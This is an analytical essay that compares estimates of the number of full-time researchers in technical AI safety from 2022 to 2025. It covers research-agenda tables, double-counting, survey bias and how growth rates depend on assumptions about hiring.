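| Mechanistic interpretability | Reverse-engineer the computations in a model | 80? | 100+ |
| EleutherAI interpretability | Build tools for studying models and their training | About 12, plus about 50 volunteers | 6 |
| Developmental interpretability | Study how structure forms during training | 10 | 10+? |
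| Capability evaluations | Test what models can and tend to do | 13 at ARC Evals, about 50 elsewhere | 100+ |
| Control evaluations | Test safeguards against a deliberately misaligned model | 10? | 9 |
| Indirect deception monitoring | Build lie detectors and similar tests | 20? | 1–10 |
| Automated alignment research | Prepare to hand alignment work to AI systems | 30? | 10–50 |
| Supervising AIs improving AIs | Track how models drift as they train on model outputs | 2 | 1–10 |
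| Learning-theoretic agenda | Develop a mathematical theory of aligned agents | 2 | 3 |
| Causal models of agents | Use causal diagrams to analyse agents' incentives | 4–8 | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | Ask whether different minds form the same concepts | 2? | 1–10 |
| Post-training | Adjust models' outputs with human or AI feedback | About 1,000 | 1,000+ |

In 2023, almost all of the 40 estimates were single numbers, often with a question mark, and only the one for causal models was a range. A year later, 35 of 54 estimates were ranges, nearly all of them 1–10 or 10–50, and another eight had a minimum but no maximum. The ranges more fairly described what an hour's reading could establish, but they hide most changes in staff, since a team that grew from two people to nine would still be listed as 1–10.

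Twelve entries had a question mark instead of a figure in 2023, and five did in 2024. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack models to expose their faults, went from unknown to 10–50, and interpretability based on high-level concepts went from unknown to 10–100. The reviewers gave no figure in either year for Google DeepMind's scalable alignment work or Anthropic's work on overseeing truthfulness. They estimated about 40 for DeepMind's main alignment team in 2023 but gave no figure in 2024. Several gaps were therefore at large companies, where one wrong guess can change a total by dozens.

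### New people and redrawn categories

The clearest sign of real growth is at FAR AI, a non-profit research group whose estimate rose from 10 FTEs to 25 while its description barely changed. Its finances are also consistent with hiring. The 2023 review reported income of about $1.5 million for 2022, and the 2024 review found about $10.3 million in publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024.

Evaluations probably grew too, though by an unknown amount. The later entry named the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which had only just been founded when Leech published the first review. The institute's staff did add to the number of evaluators in the field, but the reviewers also gave the UK and US institutes separate entries of 10–50 people each, so some people may be counted twice.

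The rise in mechanistic interpretability from 80 to more than 100 is harder to interpret. The 2023 entry was for completely reconstructing a model's algorithms from the bottom up. The 2024 entry was explicitly a catch-all, and the reviewers conceded in it that most researchers in the area had a more modest aim. They also gave sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's activity into separate concepts, their own entry, with an estimate of 10–50. Neel Nanda and Samuel Marks are among those named in both that entry and the catch-all. Recruitment may well have been strong, but comparing the 2023 and 2024 figures can't establish that.

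The estimate for deception monitoring fell from 20 in 2023 to 1–10 in 2024, probably because the work was categorised differently. The 2023 entry named Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety first and listed the centre's whole budget as its resources. In 2024 the centre had its own entry, with an estimate of 10–50, and the deception entry named mostly Anthropic staff.

The 2023 estimate of 30 people for Superalignment was for a team at OpenAI, whose named members included Aschenbrenner. The team broke up in 2024 and several of its leaders left. A reader of the 2024 review questioned in the comments why the work was still listed, and was told that the agenda continued elsewhere. The 2024 estimate of 10–50 therefore covers a different group of people working on the same agenda, including the team's former co-leader Jan Leike, who had moved to Anthropic. He is also named under a separate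 entry on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

In a few cases the reviewers noticed researchers who were already working. A commenter on the 2023 review pointed to 16 academic projects on safe learning systems, each with a US National Science Foundation grant of $250,000 to $800,000. Leech thought only one of the scientists was doing work relevant to advanced AI. The 2024 review listed the programme at 10 or more FTEs. Two 2023 entries on proving mathematically that a system is safe, at 5 and 1 FTEs, became one entry of 10–50 FTEs on "guaranteed safe AI". Some of that increase was new work funded by the British government, but the names now included Yoshua Bengio, whose project a commenter had called a big omission in 2023.

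The estimate for control evaluations fell from 10 to 9, although the reviewers wrote in 2024 that the field's turn from alignment towards control seemed to have continued. The entry covered only Redwood Research. Apollo Research, another non-profit, also produced work on control, but its staff were listed in a separate entry.

### Corrections from the people counted

Both reviews invited corrections, and the people who ran small agendas sent some. The 2023 entry on the learning-theoretic agenda first listed 3 to 6 full-time staff. A member of the group replied that there were about two, plus another major contributor, and Leech changed the figure to 2. The 2024 estimate of 3 may include that contributor rather than a new member.

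The range of 4 to 8 for causal models also came from someone in the group, who said the number depended on how one counted doctoral students who gave it part of their time. For a team this small, that choice could double the estimate. In 2024 the reviewers replaced the range with their standard 1–10, which is less informative. They did keep a correction from a member of Dovetail, a small agent foundations group, who had put the group's size at 2.

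The 2023 list included Steve Byrnes, who studies how human social instincts might inform AI design, with 1 FTE. The first version of the 2024 list omitted him, and the reviewers restored his entry after he mentioned this in a comment. Without that correction, a comparison of the two lists would have suggested that his agenda had ended.

When a reader of the 2023 review asked Leech to add doctoral students to the entry for a New York University group, he did, but explained that the names were only there to help readers orient themselves. The names therefore can't be used as a staff list. At another reader's suggestion, Leech added a separate agenda for safeguards placed around untrusted models. A researcher at Redwood Research then explained that the group saw this and its control evaluations as one method. The review therefore had two entries for a single research programme, and only one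 of them had a figure.

Most corrections to the estimates came from groups of one to eight people, who know their own numbers. The largest entries, such as interpretability at 80 people and Anthropic at 60, had no equivalent check because no individual could speak for everyone in them. A 20% error in the interpretability figure would be 16 people, eight times the size of the whole learning-theoretic agenda.

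### Adding the entries up

The reviewers published no total. The 2023 figures add up to about 500 FTEs, if post-training and EleutherAI's volunteers are left out and the one figure given as a range is counted at its midpoint. Counts by organisation at the time gave about 300 technical researchers, and double-counting explains much of the gap.

The interpretability entry listed Anthropic, Apollo, DeepMind and OpenAI as the main employers. Anthropic, Apollo and DeepMind's alignment team were listed again in a section for laboratories with several lines of work, which totals 143 FTEs. Steering models by editing their internal activity had two entries, one under interpretability with about 15 FTEs and one under control with about 20, and both named Alex Turner and Andy Zou. Without the laboratory section and the smaller steering entry, the total falls to about 340 FTEs.

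The figure of 340 is close to Hilton's technical estimate of 312, partly by luck. It leaves out people in the laboratory section whose work fits none of the listed agendas, and it counts nobody for the twelve entries without a figure. Both omissions lower the count, but the remaining overlaps raise it.

The same sum for 2024 is about 550 with every range at its lower end and about 1,350 with the closed ranges at their upper end. Seven other entries have no upper limit. The lower figure exceeds the 2023 sum only because of an entry of 80 for OpenAI's Safety Systems team. The reviewers noted that many of that team worked on blocking offensive language and copyright violations. A commenter also found that the accompanying spreadsheet listed the Center for AI Safety twice, which would inflate any total taken from its rows. These figures are too imprecise to show whether the field grew by half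 in 2024 or not at all.

Post-training affects the total more than any of this. It had about 1,000 FTEs in 2023, twice as many as all the other entries combined. Including it would triple the total, but the reviewers described it as "not really an agenda".

### What a survey can show

A survey of researchers avoids some of this double-counting. In a forum post on 2 February 2024, AE Studio, a consultancy that also does alignment research, invited alignment researchers to take a survey. It published the main findings that May, along with those of a survey of the effective altruism community.

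A survey of this kind cannot give the size of the field, because the surveyor does not know what fraction of researchers replied. If 120 people reply, the field has 300 people at a response rate of 40% and 1,200 at a rate of 10%. If 30 of the 120 work on interpretability, their share is 25% in both cases, but that could mean 75 people or 300. The survey can establish only that at least 120 people describe themselves as alignment researchers.

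Even the shares are reliable only if people on different agendas are equally likely to reply. Let Nₐ be the number of people on agenda a and rₐ their response rate. The share of replies from that agenda is

rₐNₐ / Σ_b r_bN_b,

which equals the true share when all the response rates are the same. Take a field of 100 theorists and 100 interpretability researchers. If 40% of the theorists reply, because they read the forum where the invitation appeared, and only 10% of the others do, the survey has 40 theorists and 10 interpretability researchers. Theory would seem to occupy 80% of the field when it really occupies half. Any survey that recruits through a forum carries this risk.

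A second list of names could supply the missing total. Ecologists estimate animal populations by marking one sample and seeing how many marked animals turn up in the next. By the same logic, if n₁ people answer a survey, n₂ people appear on an independent list and m people are in both, then

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m.

If a survey had 120 respondents, a list had 400 names, and 60 people were in both, the estimate would be 800. The method works only if respondents give their names and being in one group doesn't make a person more likely to be in the other. The second condition would probably fail for alignment, because people who post on the forums are easier for a reviewer to find and also more likely to see a survey there. The overlap would then be too large and the estimate of the field too small.

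## The 2025 count of about 600 full-time equivalents

In September 2025 McAleese updated his 2022 post with *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, again counting by organisation. He estimated that about 600 FTEs worked on technical AI safety, roughly twice his 2022 estimate, and about 500 on governance, policy and advocacy.

### How McAleese made the estimates

McAleese found organisations through ordinary web searches and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes a report on the results. Ryan Kidd of the training programme MATS also shared data on organisations. McAleese told a reader that he had used the Google tool only to find organisations, and had estimated the staff numbers himself after visiting their websites.

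For each organisation he looked at the team page, LinkedIn, recent outputs and the people associated with them. The final figure was "an intuitive guess based on this information". For large companies he included teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, such as Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team.

In the 2025 table, McAleese left out the lower and upper bounds and the confidence ratings for each row that he gave in 2022, so readers can't calculate a range for the total as they could then. He also dropped the "Other" row, which had included 80 independents, students and fellows. Steve Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy each have their own row, counted as 1 FTE. McAleese told a reader that he might add an "other" category for people who divide their time between safety and other work.

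Many of the figures are round. Of the 66 active organisations, 12 are listed with exactly 5 FTEs and eight with exactly 10. The ten largest organisations account for 287 FTEs, nearly half the total, while the 38 with five or fewer account for 128. The total therefore depends heavily on guesses about a few large employers.

Outside figures for some of these rows suggest that the estimates are more often too low than too high. One commenter thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, against 30 in the table. McAleese estimated 40 for Anthropic, while the data firm Glass.ai later identified 119 under a wider definition of safety work, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. His 31 for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, looks about right. METR had 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境*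 (2026), a Chinese news item based on reporting by Business Insider. The table's 10 for the Center for Human-Compatible AI seems too low, since a researcher there put its technical staff at about 18 FTEs.

### The duplicate row

McAleese's first version counted 645 FTEs, of which 620 were active in 2025. A reader noticed that it listed Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other, and wondered whether one row was for the core team and the other for volunteers at its hackathons, which are short research competitions. McAleese answered that it was a mistake, removed one row and set the other to 30. His corrected total is 629 FTEs, of which 604 are active.

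The 25 inactive FTEs belong to three groups that he marked as closed in 2024: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 10), Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (10) and Sam Bowman's group at New York University (5). MIRI did not shut down, and the non-technical table also lists it as an advocacy organisation dating from 2024, with 5 FTEs.

The correction removed 20 FTEs from Apart Research but lowered the total by only 16, from 645 to 629, because the rows of the first table add up to 649. The corrected rows do add up to 629. They cover 69 organisations, 66 of them active, but McAleese's text gives 70 and 67, and the line at the foot of the table still gives 70 organisations and 645 FTEs. The copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* on the Effective Altruism Forum still has the duplicate row and the old totals. Both versions round to about 600, but the figures 645 and 620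 come from the uncorrected data.

### The total by category

McAleese gave each organisation one category. The totals below are sums of the active rows in the corrected table. The "LLM" in "LLM safety" stands for large language model, the type of system behind chatbots, and reinforcement learning is training by reward.

| Category | Organisations | FTEs | Share | Largest row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
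| Miscellaneous | 15 | 190 | 31% | Google DeepMind and Apart Research, 30 each |
| Interpretability | 10 | 122 | 20% | Anthropic, 40 |
| Evaluations | 3 | 100 | 17% | UK AI Security Institute, 50 |
| LLM safety | 14 | 82 | 14% | OpenAI, 15 |
| Reinforcement-learning safety | 3 | 29 | 5% | David Krueger's group, 15 |
| AI security | 5 | 21 | 3% | Realm Labs and Palisade Research, 6 each |
| AI control | 2 | 11 | 2% | Redwood Research, 10 |
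| Multi-agent alignment | 2 | 11 | 2% | Vincent Conitzer, 8 |
| Interdisciplinary | 2 | 10 | 2% | PIBBSS and ACS, 5 each |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 1% | Dovetail Research, 5 |
| Seven other categories | 7 | 20 | 3% | Epoch AI, 5 |
| Total | 66 | 604 | 100% | |

McAleese wrote that the top three categories, by both organisations and FTEs, were miscellaneous research, LLM safety and interpretability. That is true by organisations, but by FTEs interpretability is second and evaluations third, ahead of LLM safety. The three evaluation groups average 33 FTEs each, while the 14 LLM safety groups average about 6. LLM safety would still be behind evaluations, with 87 FTEs, if Bowman's closed group were included.

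The miscellaneous category makes up a third of the total. McAleese described it as mostly empirical work that is hard to categorise or isn't purely about language models. His examples were scalable oversight, robustness against deliberately misleading inputs, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The category also includes Apart Research, MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which together have 78 FTEs. These organisations largely train or host researchers, who may work on any agenda and may also appear on another organisation's staff page.

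### One label for each organisation

Giving an organisation a single label assigns all its researchers to the same agenda. This is probably close to accurate for a group of three or four people working on one subject. At a large employer, it can put dozens of FTEs under the wrong agenda, even if the staff estimate is exact.

Anthropic's 40 FTEs make up a third of the interpretability total. If half of them work on other subjects, reclassifying them lowers the total from 122 to 102, about level with evaluations. The total also omits some interpretability researchers, because all 30 of Google DeepMind's FTEs are under "miscellaneous", including the interpretability team that McAleese used to explain whom he counted. If 10 of the 30 belong to that team, moving them to interpretability raises the total from 102 to 112.

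The evaluations count depends just as heavily on the UK AI Security Institute, which supplies half of the category's 100 FTEs. If 20 of the institute's 50 researchers actually work on something else, evaluations would fall to 80 FTEs and LLM safety would be the larger category. McAleese ranked the two categories in the wrong order, but they are only 18 FTEs apart, which is less than the uncertainty about what the institute's staff work on.

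The labels distort the counts for smaller agendas proportionally more. AI control has 11 FTEs, of whom 10 are at Redwood Research and one is at a small group called Luthien. Any control researchers at Anthropic are counted under interpretability, and reassigning 11 people from the large employers to control would double the category. Chain-of-thought monitoring has one group, Geodesic, with 4 FTEs. Scalable oversight has no category. The agent foundations count of 8 FTEs is less distorted because the three groups in that category specialise in it, but the count omits most independent theorists.

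The categories also help to separate alignment from other technical safety work. McAleese confirmed to a reader that his list covers misuse as well as misalignment. Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026) argued in *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment* that much of the AI safety community does indirect work, such as capability evaluations, risk assessments, control and policy. Evaluations, control, security and forecasting account for 137 FTEs in McAleese's table, which leaves at most 467 for alignment research if the labels are right. The real figure could be much lower, since Nguyen and peterbarnett also class "AI science" as indirect and were unsure how much of the work on understanding misalignment to include. The table doesn't show how much of the interpretability and miscellaneous work fits those descriptions.

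### The fitted growth rate

McAleese fitted exponential curves to his data for 2010 to 2025 and found that the number of technical organisations grew by 24% a year and the number of FTEs by 21%.

He had no staff numbers for earlier years and had to reconstruct them. In 2022 he had assumed that each organisation grew in a straight line from its founding. This time he gave every organisation its present staff for its whole existence. If nᵢ is the estimate for organisation i and fᵢ its founding year, then

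N(t) = Σᵢ nᵢ, summed over organisations with fᵢ ≤ t that had not yet closed.

Applying this rule to the corrected table gives 50 FTEs in 2010, 386 in 2022 and 604 in 2025. An exponential curve fitted to the 16 yearly totals rises by 21% a year, so the published rate is correctly calculated from the reconstructed history.

The figures for earlier years are doubtful. The rule gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in every year from 2010, when it was founded. It gives 56 researchers in total for 2015, more than half of them at DeepMind, but a commenter who was around the field that year remembered at most 30 people doing what he would have called research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high and suggested that straight-line growth might be more realistic, though wrong for organisations that expand quickly and then level off.

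Applying both rules to the same data shows how much the results depend on which rule is used. In the straight-line columns, each organisation starts from zero in its founding year, and closed groups reach their listed size in the year they closed.

| Year | 2025 table, constant staff | 2025 table, straight-line growth | 2022 table, straight-line growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 50 | 7 | 10 |
| 2016 | 108 | 26 | 25 |
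| 2020 | 154 | 70 | 107 |
| 2022 | 386 | 132 | 197 |
| 2025 | 604 | 580 | |

The field grew 16% a year between 2022 and 2025 if each organisation has always had its present number of staff, and 64% a year if each grew to that number in a straight line from its founding. Founding dates alone cannot show how fast the field grew, because both rates use the same organisations and present staff counts, and the result depends almost entirely on the assumption about hiring.

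Counting the closed groups through 2024, the yearly totals are 522 in 2023, 605 in 2024 and 604 in 2025. The flat stretch after 2024 is not evidence of a slowdown, because under the constant rule, hiring at an existing organisation can never appear as growth. A higher staff figure raises every earlier year by the same amount. The 2025 total may also be missing new organisations. When another reader said the last data point made the curves look S-shaped, McAleese replied that it was only September and that the data didn't yet include all the organisations that would be founded in 2025. New groups are also hard to find: his 2025 table has six organisations with a founding date of 2022 that were in neither of his 2022 tables.

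### Comparing the two counts

Comparing McAleese's counts from the two years is more direct. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* put the technical total at 277 in 2022, and an increase to 604 in three years is about 30% a year. But the two lists differ, and matching their rows shows where the increase came from. Conitzer's row corresponds to the Carnegie Mellon laboratory he directs, which is in the 2022 table.

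| Part of the list | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The 21 organisations in the 2022 table | 197 | 223 |
| "Other" row | 80 | No row |
| Older groups missing from the 2022 table | 0 | 143 |
| Groups founded in 2023 or later | 0 | 238 |
| Total | 277 | 604 |

The organisations that McAleese already knew about in 2022 added only 26 staff in total, or about 4% a year. Anthropic gained 25 and Apart Research 26, so the other 19 had a combined loss of 25. Some of the losses were real, such as those from the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute. Others may only reflect new guesses, including the fall from 25 to 10 at the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

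New organisations contributed the most to the increase. Groups founded since 2023 have 238 FTEs, of which 129 are at the UK AI Security Institute, METR, the interpretability company Goodfire and the evaluation group Apollo Research. This part of the increase is mostly real growth, although some of the researchers must have moved from older groups or been counted under "Other" in 2022.

According to McAleese's founding dates, the older groups, with 143 FTEs, already existed in 2022. MATS and Byrnes account for 21 of these FTEs, and the 2022 "Other" row covered MATS fellows and independent researchers. The remaining 122 or so are at groups that he had apparently missed or left out. The largest are the Stanford Center for AI Safety (20), Constellation (18), David Bau's interpretability group (12), and the groups of Sharon Li in Wisconsin and Yaodong Yang in Beijing (10 each).

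If all 122 had already been working in 2022, the earlier total should have been 399, and growth since then would be only 15% a year. If these groups were half their present size in 2022, the total should have been 338, and growth would be 21% a year. The match with McAleese's fitted rate is a coincidence, because his curve covers 15 years and uses a different assumption.

The missing "Other" row biases the comparison in the opposite direction, because the 2022 total includes 80 people of a kind the 2025 total mostly leaves out. Removing that row from the 2022 count, and MATS and Byrnes from the 2025 count, makes the comparison fairer. Growth is then 22% a year if the older groups have stayed the same size since 2022, and 31% if they have doubled. Most of these calculations are consistent with a rate between 20% and 30%. The simple figure of 30% is near the top of that range, but the two changes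 to the list partly cancel out.

One reader inferred from company staff numbers and the output of machine learning papers that AI capabilities research was growing by 30% to 40% a year, faster than safety at 21%. If safety is instead growing at 30%, the difference could almost disappear, so the data only weakly support the claim that safety research is falling behind in relative terms.

### The forecast of 484

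McAleese also compared his old growth model with the new count of 604, which he called the "true value". The model predicted 484 active technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% too low. The rounded figures in his 2022 post give only about 420, so he may have started from the fitted curve's value for 2022, about 230, instead of 200.

The 604 is an estimate from a longer list of organisations, so comparing it with his forecast tests how well he searched for organisations as much as how well he forecast. Without the 122 FTEs at older groups that the model never included, the 2025 total would be 482, almost exactly as predicted. Some of this agreement is luck, because the data behind the forecast included 50 Alignment Forum authors and the 2025 table has no equivalent row.

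### The argument from upward revisions

One commenter compared the two posts and argued that the new total was still much too low. McAleese's 2022 graph showed fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, while his 2025 graph showed more than 100 for the same year. The commenter thought that the revisions were consistently upward. A simple explanation may be that each time McAleese updates his list, he notices people who have been working on safety for years. If so, the 2025 list must also be missing people. Judging by the size of past revisions, the commenter suggested that McAleese was "probably undercounting right now by a factor of 50-100%", which would put the true figure between about 900 and 1,200.

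McAleese called this a good observation and offered two possible reasons for the revisions. He had included more organisations, which would raise many of the estimates, and he had switched from assuming straight-line growth to assuming constant staff numbers, which raises the estimates for earlier years. He did not say whether he found an undercount of 50% to 100% plausible.

His second reason fully explains the commenter's example. Assuming straight-line growth, the 2025 table gives 26 researchers in 2016 and the 2022 table gives 25, so almost none of the jump to 108 came from newly noticed people. For 2020 and 2022, the newer table gives lower figures than the older one under the same assumption. The revisions to the graph are therefore poor evidence about missing researchers.

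The commenter's general idea holds in a weaker form, because McAleese did add older groups. Those groups now have 122 FTEs, equal to 44% of his 2022 total. If they were half as large in 2022, the figure would be 22%. If his 2025 list has gaps in the same proportion, the total should be between about 740 and 870. Even this range may be too high, since some of the students at these groups could have been counted in the "Other" row, and some additions may reflect a broader definition of the field. For example, the security company Lakera dates from 2021 but might not have met the 2022 definition, which was tied to existential risk.

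This adjustment covers only missing organisations of the kind that McAleese looks for. Another commenter objected that the post measured "the number of people working at AI safety organizations" and left out many others, especially in academia, and McAleese fully agreed. The commenter also recommended searching Chinese research institutes. Yang's group at Peking University is the only Chinese entry in the technical table.

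### Use of the figure in 2026

The estimate was still circulating in 2026, when Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article about automating safety research, put the number of full-time researchers on catastrophic AI risks at about 100 in 2018, when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and at six times as many by 2025. The article names no source, but the 2025 figure matches McAleese's 600. The 2018 figure is much less certain. McAleese's data give 134 for that year assuming constant staff and about 45 assuming straight-line growth, so the number could have grown anywhere from four- or fivefold to thirteenfold since then.

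At least four forum posts from 2026 link to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. One is about the security of AI infrastructure, and another, from July, is about whether alignment work is more promising than control work.

Readers mostly took the total as a sign that the field was neglected, and one thought it puny beside the number of people working on climate change. McAleese replied that it was hard to choose a fair comparison, since the Apollo programme took about 400,000 FTEs and the law of gravitation took one. He preferred to compare the field with focused technical projects, such as the Human Genome Project, with about 3,000 researchers, and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, with about 2,000. These numbers are rough, because he got them from ChatGPT with web search. He concluded from them that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. Another reader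 answered that having too few people would be much worse than having too many, and on either view 600 would be too few.

A commenter asked for a 2026 edition, but McAleese does not appear to have published one by early October 2026. If the field has grown by 20% to 30% since his count, the total would now be between 725 and 785. METR, one of the largest employers in his table, may have grown more slowly, from the 31 staff he estimated to 35 about ten months later. According to 金融界, its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that she would ideally make the team many times larger. She said METR could raise the money but could not find enough qualified people, even with salaries of up to $503,000.

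## Ranges for about seventy agendas, December 2025 onward

Arb Research published its third annual review in December 2025, with FTE estimates for 64 of its 69 research agendas. It does not appear to have published a fourth by early October 2026, though the fourth would not be due until the end of the year, going by past timing. One of the reviewers told a commenter that the team was thinking of replacing the annual edition with a list updated in real time. In September 2026, the online copy still had the original figure for the largest agenda.

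### How the reviewers worked

The reviewers collected more than 3,000 links from preprint servers, forums, blogs, conference pages and publication lists. They had a language model filter the links cautiously and suggest an agenda for each. The model missed some relevant work and put other work under the wrong agenda, so the reviewers went through the filtered links by hand and added many more. They spent about two hours on each entry, twice as long as in 2024.

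The finished review has about 800 links, compared with about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The reviewers attributed the increase to a more thorough search and to the field's growth, which was about 20% a year according to *Methodology*. Growth of 20% would have raised the count from 300 to only 360, so most of the increase probably came from the search.

The reviewers asked ten friends in AI safety to read a draft of about 80 pages, then asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts closest to their own work. A commenter, apparently from the consultancy AE Studio, later found that the entry on the firm's work listed three real papers under invented titles and an invented critique with a placeholder link. The commenter suspected that a language model had produced these errors. The reviewers corrected the entry and told another reader that they had written the review themselves, using language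 models only for specific tasks. Since the expert readers missed these errors, they may not have looked closely at the staff estimates either.

*Methodology* explains how the reviewers found and sorted papers but not how they estimated FTEs. The reviewers used only public information and warned that this made their estimates "off by some additional unknown factor".

The reviewers also changed how they defined an agenda. The 2025 entries are based less on well-known leaders and more on the type of solution, which makes overlaps more likely. A group led by one person would once have fitted a single entry, but it may now work on three or four types of solution. The reviewers accepted the overlaps because they thought the links between agendas, papers and organisations were too complex to assign each person or paper to a single agenda.

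### The estimates

The table follows the review's order, with some names shortened.

| Area | Agenda | What the researchers do | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current behaviour | Iterative alignment | Adjust models' outputs, mostly in post-training | Over 500 "in some sense" |
| | Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model | 10–50 |
| | Control | Get useful work from possibly hostile models | 5–50 |
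| | Inference-time safeguards | Block attacks and harmful outputs during use | 100+ |
| | Chain-of-thought monitoring | Check a model's written reasoning | 10–100 |
| Model psychology | Model values | Measure and constrain models' preferences | 30 |
| | Character training | Shape a model's persona | None given |
| | Emergent misalignment | Study how narrow bad training causes broad misbehaviour | 10–50 |
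| | Model specs and constitutions | Write values and rules for models | None given |
| | Model psychopathology | Study strange failures for clues about how models generalise | 5–20 |
| Better data | Data filtering | Remove harmful material before training | 10–50 |
| | Hyperstition studies | Study how stories about AI shape AI | 1–10 |
| | Data poisoning defence | Detect malicious training examples | 5–20 |
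| | Synthetic data for alignment | Train on AI-generated examples and feedback | 50–150 |
| | Data quality for alignment | Improve human feedback | 20–50 |
| Goal robustness | Mild optimisation | Make AI settle for good enough | 10–50 |
| | Reinforcement-learning safety | Fix flaws in learning from rewards | 20–70 |
| | Assistance games | Formalise how AI learns what people want | None given |
| | Harm reduction for open weights | Make downloadable models resist malicious retraining | 10–100 |
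| | "Neglected approaches" | Prototype overlooked ideas | 15 |
| Interpretability | Reverse engineering | Reconstruct a model's algorithms | 100–200 |
| | Extracting latent knowledge | Decode what a model knows but does not state | 20–40 |
| | Lie and deception detectors | Detect false or deceptive outputs | 10–50 |
| | Model diffing | Compare a model before and after further training | 10–30 |
| | Sparse coding | Split a model's activity into separate concepts | 50–100 |
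| | Causal abstractions | Match a network to a simpler causal model | 10–30 |
| | Data attribution | Trace behaviour to training examples | 30–60 |
| | Pragmatic interpretability | Apply simple tools to safety problems | 30–60 |
| | Other interpretability | Try alternative frameworks | 30–60 |
| | Developmental interpretability | Study how structure forms during training | 10–50 |
| | Representation geometry | Look for structure in internal representations | 10–50 |
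| | Human inductive biases | Connect AI learning with human learning | 4 |
| | Monitoring concepts | Watch for internal signs of, say, deception | 50–100 |
| | Activation engineering | Steer models by editing their internal activity | 20–100 |
| Safety by construction | Guaranteed-safe AI | Prove that outputs meet a specification | 10–100 |
| | Scientist AI | Build AI that predicts but does not act | 1–10 |
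| | Brain-like AGI safety | Draw on human social instincts | 1–5 |
| AI-assisted alignment | Weak-to-strong generalisation | Supervise strong models with weaker ones | 2–20 |
| | Supervising AIs improving AIs | Track drift as AI systems train others | 1–10 |
| | AI explanations of AIs | Build AI tools that explain models | 15–30 |
| | Debate | Have AIs argue in front of a judge | None given |
| | Introspection training | Train models to explain their own workings | 2–20 |
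| Theory | Agent foundations | Clarify concepts such as agency | None given |
| | Tiling agents | Keep goals stable through self-modification | 1–10 |
| | High-actuation spaces | Infer goals whatever the AI runs on | 1–10 |
| | Asymptotic guarantees | Prove safety given unlimited resources | 5–10 |
| | Heuristic explanations | Formalise explanations of networks | 1–10 |
| | Behaviour alignment theory | Prove properties of powerful agents | 1–10 |
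| | Other corrigibility | Study why AI might resist correction | 1–10 |
| | Natural abstractions | Ask whether different minds share concepts | 1–10 |
| | Learning-theoretic agenda | Develop a mathematical theory of aligned agents | 3 |
| Multiple agents | Aligning to context | Fit AI to real roles and institutions | 5 |
| | Aligning to the social contract | Derive rules from civic deliberation | 5–10 |
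| | Theory for multiple AIs | Model interactions with game theory | 10 |
| | Tools for multiple AIs | Test and audit groups of AI systems | 10–15 |
| | Aligned to who? | Allow for differing human values | 5–15 |
| | Aligning what? | Align institutions and systems, not single AIs | 5–10 |
| Evaluations | AGI metrics | Measure progress to human-level generality | 10–50 |
| | Capability | Test what models can and tend to do | 100+ |
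| | Autonomy | Test long tasks done alone | 10–50 |
| | Weapons of mass destruction | Test biological and chemical knowledge | 10–50 |
| | Situational awareness | Test whether models recognise tests | 30–70 |
| | Steganography | Test whether models can hide messages | 1–10 |
| | Deception | Look for deceptive behaviour | 30–80 |
| | Scheming | Look for hidden long-term aims | 30–60 |
| | Sandbagging | Look for deliberate underperformance | 10–50 |
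| | Self-replication | Test whether AI can copy itself | 10–20 |
| | Red-teaming | Attack models to expose faults | 100+ |
| | Other | Test honesty, flattery and so on | 20–50 |

### Why the sums are not headcounts

Without iterative alignment, the low ends of the ranges add up to 1,142 FTEs, and the high ends add up to 2,872 if the three other entries without an upper limit count as 100 each. Counting iterative alignment as 500 raises the sums to 1,642 and 3,372.

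In the 2024 review, the sums without post-training were about 550 and 1,350, so both roughly doubled in a year. The reviewers thought the field grew by only about a fifth in that time. The new list of agendas and the wider search probably explain most of the difference.

The low and high sums would be correct only if every agenda were at the bottom or top of its range, respectively. Even a figure between them would not be a headcount, because the reviewers did not say whether they divided the time of people who appear under several agendas, and may have counted some of them more than once.

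At least one entry looks like a duplicate. "Pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" have the same ten names in the same order and the same estimate of 30–60 FTEs. Their lists of papers differ, so the reviewers may have split one entry in two and copied the names and estimate into both. If so, the sums are 30 to 60 FTEs too high.

A few estimates are hard to believe. The review puts mild optimisation at 10–50 FTEs, but it gives no names and lists only four papers and posts, three of which Roland Pihlakas wrote or co-wrote. Other entries seem to fall outside the review's scope. The reviewers excluded misuse, yet they included safeguards against people who retrain open models for harmful purposes and tests of whether models can help make weapons. These two entries add 20 FTEs to the low total and 150 to the high one.

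The five agendas with no estimate have the opposite effect. One is agent foundations, which has eight names listed. Another is character training, which has Anthropic and OpenAI listed among others and could easily involve dozens of people.

### How much the name lists overlap

Most entries include a list headed "some names". Leaving out organisations, and the separate lists for each company, these lists contain 507 name entries for 392 different people, if "Sahil K" and "Sahil" are the same person and so on. The ratio is

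507 / 392 ≈ 1.29.

About four in five people (309) appear once, 60 appear twice and 18 appear three times. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind appears four times, and Neel Nanda, Jack Lindsey, Jacob Steinhardt and Stephen Casper each appear five times.

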